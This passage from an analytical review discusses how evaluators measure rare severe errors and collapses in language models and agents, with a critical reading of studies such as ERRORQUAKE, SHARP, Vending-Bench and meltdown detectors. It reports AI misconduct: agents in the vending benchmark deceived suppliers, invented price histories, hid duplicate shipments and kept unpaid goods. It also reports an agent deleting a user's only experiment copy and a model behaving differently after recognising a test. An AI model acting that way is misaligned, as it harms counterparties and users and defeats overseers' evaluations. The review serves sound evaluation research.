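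These errors are not collapses, but the study is still useful because it separates how often a model is wrong from how badly.

Wang summarises severity with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

N(m) is the number of errors with severity m or higher. The slope b gives the rate at which errors become rarer as they become more severe. If b is 1, each additional point of severity makes errors ten times rarer. If b is 0.5, it makes them only about three times rarer, so a small b means a heavy tail. To estimate b, Wang takes the errors at or above some cutoff and calculates

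b = 0.434 / (average severity − cutoff + 0.25)

where 0.434 is log₁₀ e and 0.25 is half the width of a step on the scale. The slope describes only the shape of the tail above the cutoff. It does not depend on how many errors are up there.

The main result is that, using human scores, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models have error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but 95% intervals for the slope b that do not overlap. Using the model judges' scores, there are 31 such pairs. Wang's leading example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral 14B, which were each wrong on 58.6% of questions but had slopes of 0.66 and 1.12, so DeepSeek-V3.2 should have a much heavier tail.

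Wang's own counts do not support this. At severity 3 or above, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 4,261 errors per million questions and Ministral 14B made 4,260. These figures come from an earlier set of 4,000 questions, on which each model made about 17 such errors. Ministral 14B made more errors than DeepSeek-V3.2 both at severity 2.5 or above and at 3.5 or above.

The slopes differ largely because the cutoffs differ. Wang's procedure sets each model's cutoff at the point above which the formula fits best. This gives a cutoff of 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is low enough to include every error, and 2.5 for Ministral 14B. A low cutoff tends to produce a low slope. The slopes of the fourteen dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) lie between 0.24 and 0.64 when every model has a cutoff of 0.5, and between 0.57 and 1.31 with the cutoffs from Wang's procedure.

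This affects most of the 31 pairs. In Wang's full table of results for the model judges, 19 of the pairs include DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma 2 27B, the only two models with a cutoff of 0.5. Only three pairs compare models with the same cutoff.

The slopes also change between versions of the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a slope of 0.66 in the text and 0.60 in the full table, and Ministral 14B has 1.12 in the text and 0.99 in the table. Seed-OSS 36B has the heaviest tail in the 4,000-question version, with a slope of 0.57 and a cutoff of 0.5. In the full table, its slope is 0.90, its cutoff is 2.5, and it ranks fifth.

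The broader finding still holds despite these problems, but in a weaker form. When Wang uses one cutoff for every model, 22 pairs remain at a cutoff of 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, but only 2 at 3.0. A simpler test, which ignores the slopes and compares the number of errors at severity 3 or above, shows significant differences in 58 pairs with similar error rates, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

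Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next-80B are a better example than the one Wang chose. They were wrong on 61% and 59% of questions, but they made 9,750 and 3,252 severe errors per million. An organisation choosing between them by error rate would see almost no difference and might end up with three times as many severe errors. Comparing their slopes (b) would not have revealed the difference either, because they are nearly the same, at 1.00 and 1.05. Wang also tried to use b to predict severe errors from mild ones, but the predictions failed.

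All these counts depend on model judges that often disagreed. Reliability, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.37 for a single judge and 0.55 for the average of two. A manual check of 340 answers scored 2 found that a third of the scores were too harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught everything a human rater considered severe, but more than four in five of the answers they flagged at 2.5 or above were false alarms. The true number of severe errors is probably well below these counts. The ranking by slope also depends on fine distinctions between scores. When Wang merged the scale's nine levels into five, the new ranking correlated at only 0.16 with the original.

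The human scores behind the figure of 85 pairs are harder to assess. Wang describes a study in which three raters scored 519 answers from fifteen models and agreed fairly well, with a reliability of 0.85 for their average. But fifteen models are too few to form all 210 pairs. Wang also mentions human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers, without explaining who produced them or how. Until someone reproduces those scores, the 31 pairs from the model judges and the direct comparisons of severe errors are safer evidence.

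### Rankings by mean and by tail average

A ranking by tail average avoids the slope and its cutoffs, because it measures the worst cases directly. Abhishek and colleagues used one in *SHARP* to compare models for social harm. Three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. The four scores h₁ to h₄ combine into one risk score:

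L = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − ln(1 − h₃) − ln(1 − h₄)

Scores of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 give a risk score of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 1.24. The logarithm stretches the severe end of the scale, so an increase from 0.9 to 0.99 on one dimension adds as much as an increase from 0 to 0.9. Unlike the EMPA index, SHARP therefore has no low cap on the penalty for a bad response.

| Model | Mean risk | Average of the worst 5% | Share of total risk from the worst 5% |
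|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 19% |

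The two rankings are almost identical. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the pair described earlier, change places, and their means differ by far less than the uncertainty in either. Abhishek and colleagues also calculated a mean on a scale that stops at 1, and it changes the order of only two neighbouring pairs. This suggests that the rankings don't agree merely because the logarithm gives severe responses extra weight in the mean.

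The paper presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a case in which the tail average would reverse a decision. In its table, however, the models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. Their tail averages differ by 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 1.25, so the true difference could easily be zero. The table also has no example to support the paper's claim that models with similar means can differ more than twofold in the tail.

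Averages therefore gave a fairly good picture of how these eleven models ranked, but not of how the harm was distributed. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the worst 5% of prompts account for about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total risk but only a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. Llama 3.1 405B does moderately badly on many prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safer on both measures, but more of its remaining risk comes from a small number of bad responses, which a typical user might never encounter.

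Qwen3-235B ranks fifth on both measures, so its tail does not look unusually severe for its average in SHARP. This is only weak evidence against the "steady giant" reading, because SHARP tests single replies rather than long dialogues. It also collected one response per prompt, which would miss most failures that occur at random. Two of the judge models scored their own replies as well as those of other models, although removing any one judge changed the ranking only slightly. A model can also get a low risk score by refusing to answer.

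Training can change how far a model's worst outputs fall below its average. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) compares language models trained to do well on average with models whose training gives extra weight to bad outcomes. It reports the average of the worst quarter of 100 samples as a percentage of the mean, where higher scores are better and 100% would mean no drop. The second group had higher percentages, with the largest gains on prompts where the safest response differed from the preferred one.

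However, the worst quarter is a broad tail, and a gain there may not extend to one-in-a-thousand failures. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. A model with a mean of 2 and a tail average of 1 scores 50%, but adding 8 points to every result would raise that to 90% without changing the model's behaviour.

### Whether larger models have more severe tails

Wang reports in ERRORQUAKE that larger dense models have heavier tails, a claim that resembles the Echo-N1 team's warning about very large models. The rank correlation between size and slope was −0.56 on the model judges' scores and −0.86 on human scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that every larger model had a lower slope than every smaller one.

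The sign of the correlation depends on the cutoff. With a single cutoff for all fourteen dense models, the correlation is +0.84 at 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5, which means larger models have lighter tails. Wang argues that both results are real, because larger models make fewer small slips but a higher proportion of their remaining errors are catastrophic. The counts of severe errors do not support the claim that this proportion is higher. The table below groups the dense models by size, excluding Mistral Medium 3, whose size the paper does not state.

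| Dense models | Errors of severity 3 or above, per million questions | Share of all errors that reach severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters | 13,900 to 62,700 | 4.9% to 16.2% |
| Five models with 8 to 14 billion | 4,300 to 17,800 | 0.7% to 5.2% |
| Four models with 24 to 36 billion | 3,500 to 6,800 | 0.6% to 1.1% |

The larger models made fewer severe errors, and a smaller proportion of their errors were severe. Part of this difference may come from the scoring. The second judge often failed to return a score for the small models' answers, and only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers have two scores. The average of two scores is rarely extreme unless both judges agree, so having only one score per answer would inflate a small model's count of severe errors. But the trend also holds between the middle and top groups, which include several models with few missing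 scores. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion total parameters, made 5,003 severe errors per million, fewer than any dense model with under 14 billion.

For most of the larger models, at most one of the 4,000 answers scored a 4, the top of the scale. These counts are too small to rule out a real difference in the rate of outright fabrication.

The negative correlation has other weaknesses. Adjusting for error rate shrinks it to −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang reports a p-value of 0.006 for the correlation of −0.56, but with fourteen models it should be about 0.04. The smaller p-value fits the correlation of −0.69 from the 4,000-question version. When Wang removed each judge in turn, the correlation stayed negative in all 22 cases but was statistically significant in only 6.

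The stronger correlation of −0.86 covers eleven dense models. If it comes from the 519-answer study, it uses about 35 answers per model. Even if all of them were above the cutoff, the standard error of each slope would be about 17% of its value. The sample was also stratified by severity, meaning Wang chose how many answers came from each severity band. Unless Wang corrected for this, the slopes partly reflect that choice.

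The raters in the same study also classified the cause of each error, which points to a possible mechanism. Among mild errors, 71% were failures to retrieve a fact and none were fabrications, while 39% of the most severe errors were fabrications. Wang suggests that larger models shift towards fabrication, but the paper gives only the share of retrieval errors for small models (44.7%) and the share of fabrications for large ones (29.2%), so readers can't compare the two groups directly.

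No dense model in the study has more than 36 billion parameters. Wang tried to include Llama 3.1 405B, but the service that hosted it rejected most of the requests. SHARP tested that model and Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model had a worse tail average, 8.40 against 7.93, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.36 to 2.44. Its mean was also slightly worse, so it is not an example of a model with a good average and a hidden tail. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, because Llama 3.3 is a later release and Meta may have improved its training in other ways.

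## Finding a collapse in recorded runs

A collapse that hardly changes an average is still recorded in the trajectory, but someone has to find it among thousands of ordinary steps. In an early example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agent emailed wholesalers, ordered stock, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. Each of these tasks is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens and had to store anything older in notes and databases.

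Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had the highest average final net worth over five runs, at $2,218. A person who tried the task once reached $844. Claude's worst run ended at $476.

Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model believed an order had arrived when it hadn't, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It wrongly concluded that ten days without sales would end the simulation, searched for a support team that did not exist, and emailed imaginary executives to say the business was about to fail. It then declared the business closed. When the $2 fee still appeared on its account the next day, it tried to contact the FBI.

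None of Claude's five runs ended below $476, so this episode lost at most $24 of the starting money, the same amount an agent would have lost by doing nothing for twelve days. The final balance shows that the run made no profit, but readers can find the disorder only in the transcript.

Backlund and Petersson report that every model had runs that derailed because it misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which it rarely recovered. They found no clear link between these failures and when the agent's 30,000-token context window filled up. This is some evidence against a simple memory explanation, but each model had only five runs.

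### The same test in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, delayed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515 ± $1,074, while Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094. Each average covers five runs.

The page does not define the ± figure, but the figure still limits how bad the worst run could have been. If it is a standard error, which allows more spread than a standard deviation would, the lowest of five runs can be at most four standard errors below the average. By that calculation, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and eight other leading models finished every run with at least about $2,100, more than four times the starting balance, so none of them could have gone bankrupt in any run.

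A shorter collapse followed by a recovery would not show up in the balance, but Andon Labs reports that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. Some of the improvement may come from the new version's better tools for notes and reminders and its clearer scoring rules.

The problems reported for recent models involve coherent misbehaviour in pursuit of profit, which a search for disordered runs would miss. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol, whose average of $14,428 was second only to GPT-6 Astra's, kept goods it had not paid for.

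### Plots and simple rules

The simplest way to look for a collapse is to plot every run separately. In a plot of net worth, a derailed vending run shows up as a line that goes flat while the others rise. A similar plot revealed Qwen3-235B's divergent dialogue. But a plot shows only the quantity on its axes, so a chart of net worth won't show that an agent emailed the FBI. A flat line can also be harmless, as when an agent has plenty of stock and is waiting for customers.

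If the test gives each run a position, as the Echo-N1 test does, an evaluator can divide the length of the path by the distance between its ends. A path of 40 steps of one unit each that finishes four units from its start has a ratio of 10, which suggests wandering. A run that heads steadily the wrong way has a ratio of 1, so the evaluator also needs to check the direction. Sensible backtracking raises the ratio too, as when a programmer tries a fix, sees it fail and undoes it, returning to the start.

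Loops that repeat exactly are easy to search for. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) stopped a run whenever the agent called the same tool with the same arguments at least three times within six steps. This rule catches an agent that alternates between two calls, but it misses one that cycles through three, because each call then appears only twice in any six steps. It also misses an agent that changes one word each time, and it can raise a false alarm when an agent repeatedly checks whether a long job has finished. Because the run is stopped, the record doesn't show whether the agent would have recovered.

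Reviewers can find contradictions by comparing the agent's statements with a log of the environment. In the vending run, the inventory log would have shown that the order had not arrived. This works only where the true state is logged, which it isn't in a conversation about someone's feelings. An agent that changes its mind after learning something new can also appear to contradict itself.

### The meltdown detector

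Khanal and colleagues also built a detector for what they call meltdown, when an agent goes from making coherent progress to looping, contradicting itself or inventing tool results. The detector uses only the names of the tools the agent calls. Their agents had seven tools, including ones to read a file, write a file, list a folder, run a command and search the web.

At each step, the detector takes the last five calls and works out the share p of calls that went to each tool. It then computes the entropy, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread over different tools:

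H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The meltdown onset point is the first step at which H is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. If no step meets both conditions, the run counts as having no meltdown.

Only seven values of H are possible with five calls.

| How the five calls divide among tools | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711 |
|---|---|---|
| All five to one tool | 0 | No |
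| 4 and 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3 and 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

With this threshold, the detector can therefore respond only when an agent has used at least four different tools in five calls.

Suppose a coding agent starts by reading five files, so its entropy at step 5 is 0. It then lists a folder, reads another file, writes a fix, rereads the file and runs the tests. These five calls divide 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the entropy at step 10 is

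H = 0.4 × 1.32 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.92

This is above the threshold and higher than at step 5, so the detector reports a meltdown at step 10, although the agent has done nothing wrong. An agent that reads the same file over and over has an entropy of 0, so it never sets off the detector.

Khanal and colleagues illustrate disorganised behaviour with a sequence of reads and writes and one search. That sequence involves only three tools, and its entropy falls below the threshold. They also suggest that strong models melt down by calling one tool repeatedly with small variations, but that would lower the entropy.

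The researchers had planned to choose the detector's thresholds by comparing it with episodes labelled by hand. Instead, they set the thresholds automatically from 1,590 runs on short tasks and left the labelling for later. The table for how many alarms are correct and how many meltdowns the detector catches is empty.

### Whether stronger models melt down more

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Every model tried every task three times in each of two set-ups, which produced 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the share of runs flagged as meltdowns in the standard set-up.

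| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long | Success on very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% | 10% | 5% | 19% | 80% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 13% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1% | 4% | 2% | 0% | 67% |
| Six weaker models | 0–2% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% | 8–56% |

The paper calls this a paradox because two of the best models have the highest meltdown rates. Its explanation is that strong models attempt ambitious, elaborate strategies that sometimes get out of control, while weak models follow a shallow routine and fail without melting down.

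Strong models use more of their tools in quick succession, which is what the detector measures. That could explain the figures at least as well as more frequent collapses would. On medium tasks, the detector flagged 10% of DeepSeek V3's runs, but the model failed only about 7% of all its runs on those tasks, so at least a quarter of the flagged runs must have succeeded. Kimi K2.5 did as well as DeepSeek V3 on very long tasks with about a fifth as many alarms, so ability alone doesn't account for the alarm rates. We can't tell from the table whether stronger models collapse more often until someone reads a sample of the flagged runs.

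The detector could still help a tester decide which runs to read first. Khanal and colleagues suggest restarting from the last verified checkpoint after an alarm, which would do little harm if the alarm were false.

### Where long runs go wrong

Success falls as tasks get longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. The study collected more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. Success fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came after only a few extensions in web tasks, and later in database and operating-system tasks.

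Success can drop sharply without disordered behaviour. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and one wrong step fails the task, it completes ten-step tasks about 60% of the time and fifty-step tasks only 8% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore looked at the failed runs and had a model sort them into seven categories. Misread surroundings, misunderstood instructions, bad planning and accumulated errors made up 72.5% of failures. The rest came from memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions.

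These shares depend on a model judge that the team checked against one person on 40 trajectories. Agreement was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the judge's agreement with a different expert might have been lower.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined individual steps. They assembled 2,518 trajectories from software engineering, work in a computer terminal and bioinformatics, and annotators marked the first mistake in each. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

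After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs and never noticed the error in 38.5%. Mistakes also clustered. In the terminal tasks, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. In the software engineering tasks, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%.

This resembles the start of a collapse, but most of these clusters must have been short. If the chance of an error depended only on the previous step, a streak of errors in the terminal tasks would last 2.4 steps on average, and fewer than 1% of streaks would reach ten. The pooled figures also mix easy runs with hard ones, and errors would cluster in the hard runs even if no mistake caused another.

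Feedback from the environment made a large difference to whether agents recovered from mistakes. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task in 72% of those runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute these recoveries to failing tests and error messages. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but recovered in only 19% of runs. Within each domain, noticing the mistake hardly changed the chance of recovery.

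A tester can't always find one moment when a run went wrong, because in 588 runs, 23% of the total, the agent failed without any single decisive mistake. A tester who reads only the end of a transcript will usually see nothing wrong, since about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

### Human readers and model judges

Reading the whole transcript is the most dependable method, but it is slow, and people don't always agree. The annotators recruited by Rahman and colleagues agreed at 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and at 0.73 on which step contained it.

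Searching for suspicious keywords is much faster, but it missed 77% of the 65 unsafe actions found in an audit of the same trajectories. Three-quarters of the 65 were irreversible. In one run that counted as solved, the agent had freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long-running experiment. A command that deletes a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or weeks of work.

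Model judges can read everything, but they were unreliable too. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on finding the first mistake in each failed run. The best scores were 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in the terminal tasks. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best scores to about 50%, so a judge can at least narrow down where a person should look.

The team reports that judges are much better at telling whether a run failed at all. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best F1 was 69.9% for software and 88.2% for the terminal tasks. But three-quarters of the terminal runs in the test had failed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7%. Flagging every software run would score 67.5%, higher than five of the six models.

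The false alarms are the bigger problem. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.5 flagged about 55% of the sound software runs and 80% of the sound terminal runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound software runs, but it missed 68% of the failures.

Collapses are rarer than the failures in this test, so false alarms matter more. Suppose one run in a thousand is a collapse, and a judge catches every collapse but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. In a thousand runs, it would flag about eleven, ten of them wrongly. A person could read all eleven, but using the judge's count as the collapse rate would overstate it about elevenfold.

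Training can improve a judge. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their step-by-step labels. It located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt.

### What error incoherence adds

All these methods examine one run at a time, but measuring error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, requires comparing repeated attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues measured it for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. For coding, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and split the error on those tests into bias and variance.

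The Anthropic hot mess paper sorted questions by the average length of the model's reasoning and found that error incoherence rose with length for every model and task. It calls this its most robust finding. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* objects that sorting by length allows other explanations. Difficulty is an obvious one, since harder questions need longer reasoning and may also produce more scattered answers.

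Hägele and colleagues recognise that the sorting selects for difficulty, and they partly address this in another experiment. They split the attempts at each question into those longer and shorter than the median. Errors were less consistent in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same. This removes differences between questions, but it doesn't show that length causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it is already unsure. In fact, when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, their errors became slightly more consistent.

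The relation between error incoherence and model size is mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. In a survey, people rated more intelligent entities, including animals and organisations, as less coherent.

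In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the paper shifts between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. In the post's discussion, a member of the research team agreed the word had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post and revised it, but defended the paper itself, pointing out that two of the three experiments on scale showed incoherence rising with intelligence. Those two are the survey and the small trained models, so the evidence from actual language models is still the mixed result for Qwen3. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single measure hides failures with different causes and remedies.

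For rare collapses, the main limitation is that a high share of variance is not the same as a severe tail. Consider a task that a model fails at random in a fraction p of its attempts, with each failure scored 1 and each success 0. Then

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p)

error incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

A model that fails half the time has an error incoherence of 0.5, and one that fails 1% of the time has 0.99. The second score is higher only because failures are rarer, and it would be the same whether the failure was a misspelt name or a deleted database.

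One critic made a similar point with an imaginary model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is a millionth. Nearly all its error is incoherent, but its total error is tiny. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be reassuring, because any bad behaviour would be less consistent from one run to the next. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that a model will persistently pursue a wrong goal, but it is less reassuring about accidents, which a single run can cause. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but Hägele and colleagues note that this may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible.

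### Running the suspect case again

Once a tester has found an apparent collapse, the next step is to rerun the case, say twenty times, with the same settings. The count should exclude the original run, because the tester picked it for having collapsed.

If ten of the twenty new runs collapse, the exact 95% interval for the collapse rate on that case is 27% to 73%, and something in the case is almost certainly triggering the failure. Even three collapses would be evidence of a trigger, because a model that collapsed at random in one run in thirty on every case would collapse three or more times in twenty runs only about 3% of the time. The tester should also repeat a few other cases of similar length and difficulty, since a model that collapses on those too has a broader weakness.

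The tester learns less from a clean result, because twenty runs without a collapse are compatible with any collapse rate up to about 14% on this case. If each run has a one-in-thirty chance of collapse, twenty clean runs are slightly more likely than not. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

The runs must also be able to differ. If the model always chooses the most likely token and its environment doesn't change, twenty identical transcripts count as only one observation. In a long dialogue, it helps to restart some runs from a saved copy of the conversation that ends just before the first bad reply. If the model collapses often from there but rarely from the beginning, the trigger is probably something that built up during the conversation.

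Repeated collapses don't prove that the model is at fault, because a faulty judge, simulator or connection can also cause them. The judge is the easiest to check. The tester can have it score the same transcript several times, try a different judge, and ask a person to read the transcript without seeing any scores. If the scores for the same transcript change, the judge is the problem.

To check whether the simulator caused the collapse, the tester should read the simulated person's side of the conversation and put other models through the same situation. The tester should also check whether the model recognised the test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 after working out that it was in a simulation. It recalled details from the published paper, took a supplier's bankruptcy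 for a set-up and treated customer complaints as test questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Such suspicion could recur in every repeat and look like a weakness in running a business, even though the model might behave differently with real suppliers.

Software faults can be harder to spot. Aigazine's *Kimi K2 model takes lead on VendingBench as top opensource performer* reports that Kimi K2 Thinking got different results on the vending test through a third-party host than through the service of its developer, Moonshot. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, three models ran out of their daily quota after finishing the short tasks but before reaching the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Two other models returned "not found" errors because their only host had no capacity. To catch such faults, a tester can keep every error message,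 run the suspect case through a second host and count the planned runs that never finished.

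## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

A tester can rerun a suspect case only if a test has produced one, and a test of ordinary size usually misses a rare failure altogether. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs include no failure is

chance of seeing nothing = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each run, the probability that a test of 1,000 runs shows no failures is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The same model would fail about a hundred times in a million uses.

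### What a clean test rules out

A tester can rule out a failure rate p with 95% confidence after n clean runs if a model with that rate would pass all n runs no more than 5% of the time. For independent runs, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3 / p when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. Equivalently, n clean runs put an upper limit of about 3 / n on the failure rate.

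In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to eight public test suites. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on it rules out failure rates above about one in 700. Kaur still thinks such tests are useful for common failures. On a test with 520 prompts, a model that fails 0.5% of the time is about 14 times as likely to get a clean result as one that fails 1% of the time. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.3, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two models.

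The formula assumes independent runs, but developers often write many test prompts from the same template, and a model tends to pass or fail these together. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 2,100 prompts provide about as much information as 620 independent ones.

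A test with no failures also puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is partly by design, since those tests imitate attackers rather than ordinary users.

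OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to get more realistic inputs. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it and replaces the old model's reply with one written by the new model. It used about 1.3 million conversations to study several releases and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, although the largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

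Even this method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI notes that a million replays would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, and by the formula above the chance of missing it is again about 90%. The method also regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a collapse that builds up over many of the new model's own replies.

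If an agent can try repeatedly, how much a clean test shows also depends on what happens after each failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. A tester starts the agent at each stage ten times, and it never completes any of them. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The test results support that claim for at least 169 attempts in real use if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

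The difference arises because an agent that starts over must succeed four times in a row, while one that keeps its progress can retry each stage until it succeeds. The same reasoning would apply to an accident that requires several mishaps, if the damage from each one persists until the next.

### Forecasting from near misses

A near-failure and an easy success both add zero to a count of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use the near-failures to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

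The method needs a *risk score*, a continuous measure of how close a model came to failing on an input. Jones and colleagues start from the probability p that the model's reply to a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They can estimate p by sampling many replies, or calculate it directly if the behaviour is a particular sentence, because a language model assigns a probability to every token. They then convert p into a score:

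risk score = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, 1% gives −1.5, 50% gives 0.4 and 99% gives 4.6. The score has no upper limit, and it spreads out both very small probabilities and those close to 1.

The next step uses the survival function S(x), which is the share of inputs that score above x. If the test has m inputs, the usual estimate of S at the i-th highest score is i / (m + 1). The highest of 1,000 scores therefore counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, and the tenth highest as a one-in-100 event. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

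ln S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative, since higher scores are rarer. To forecast the score that one input in n will exceed, they set S to 1 / n and solve:

forecast score = −(ln n + b) / a

The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of curves, including the Gumbel family, for which ln S becomes nearly straight far enough into the tail. Jones and colleagues expect this family by analogy with how smoothly language models improve with more training. The analogy is only suggestive, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it works in experiments.

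The forecast scores also give the chance of at least one bad reply in n uses:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one bad reply can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 10,000 prompts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of getting at least one is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 prompts to elicit each answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. In most tests, they calculated each prompt's score from the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful fact. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with measurements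 on much larger sets. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each sample.

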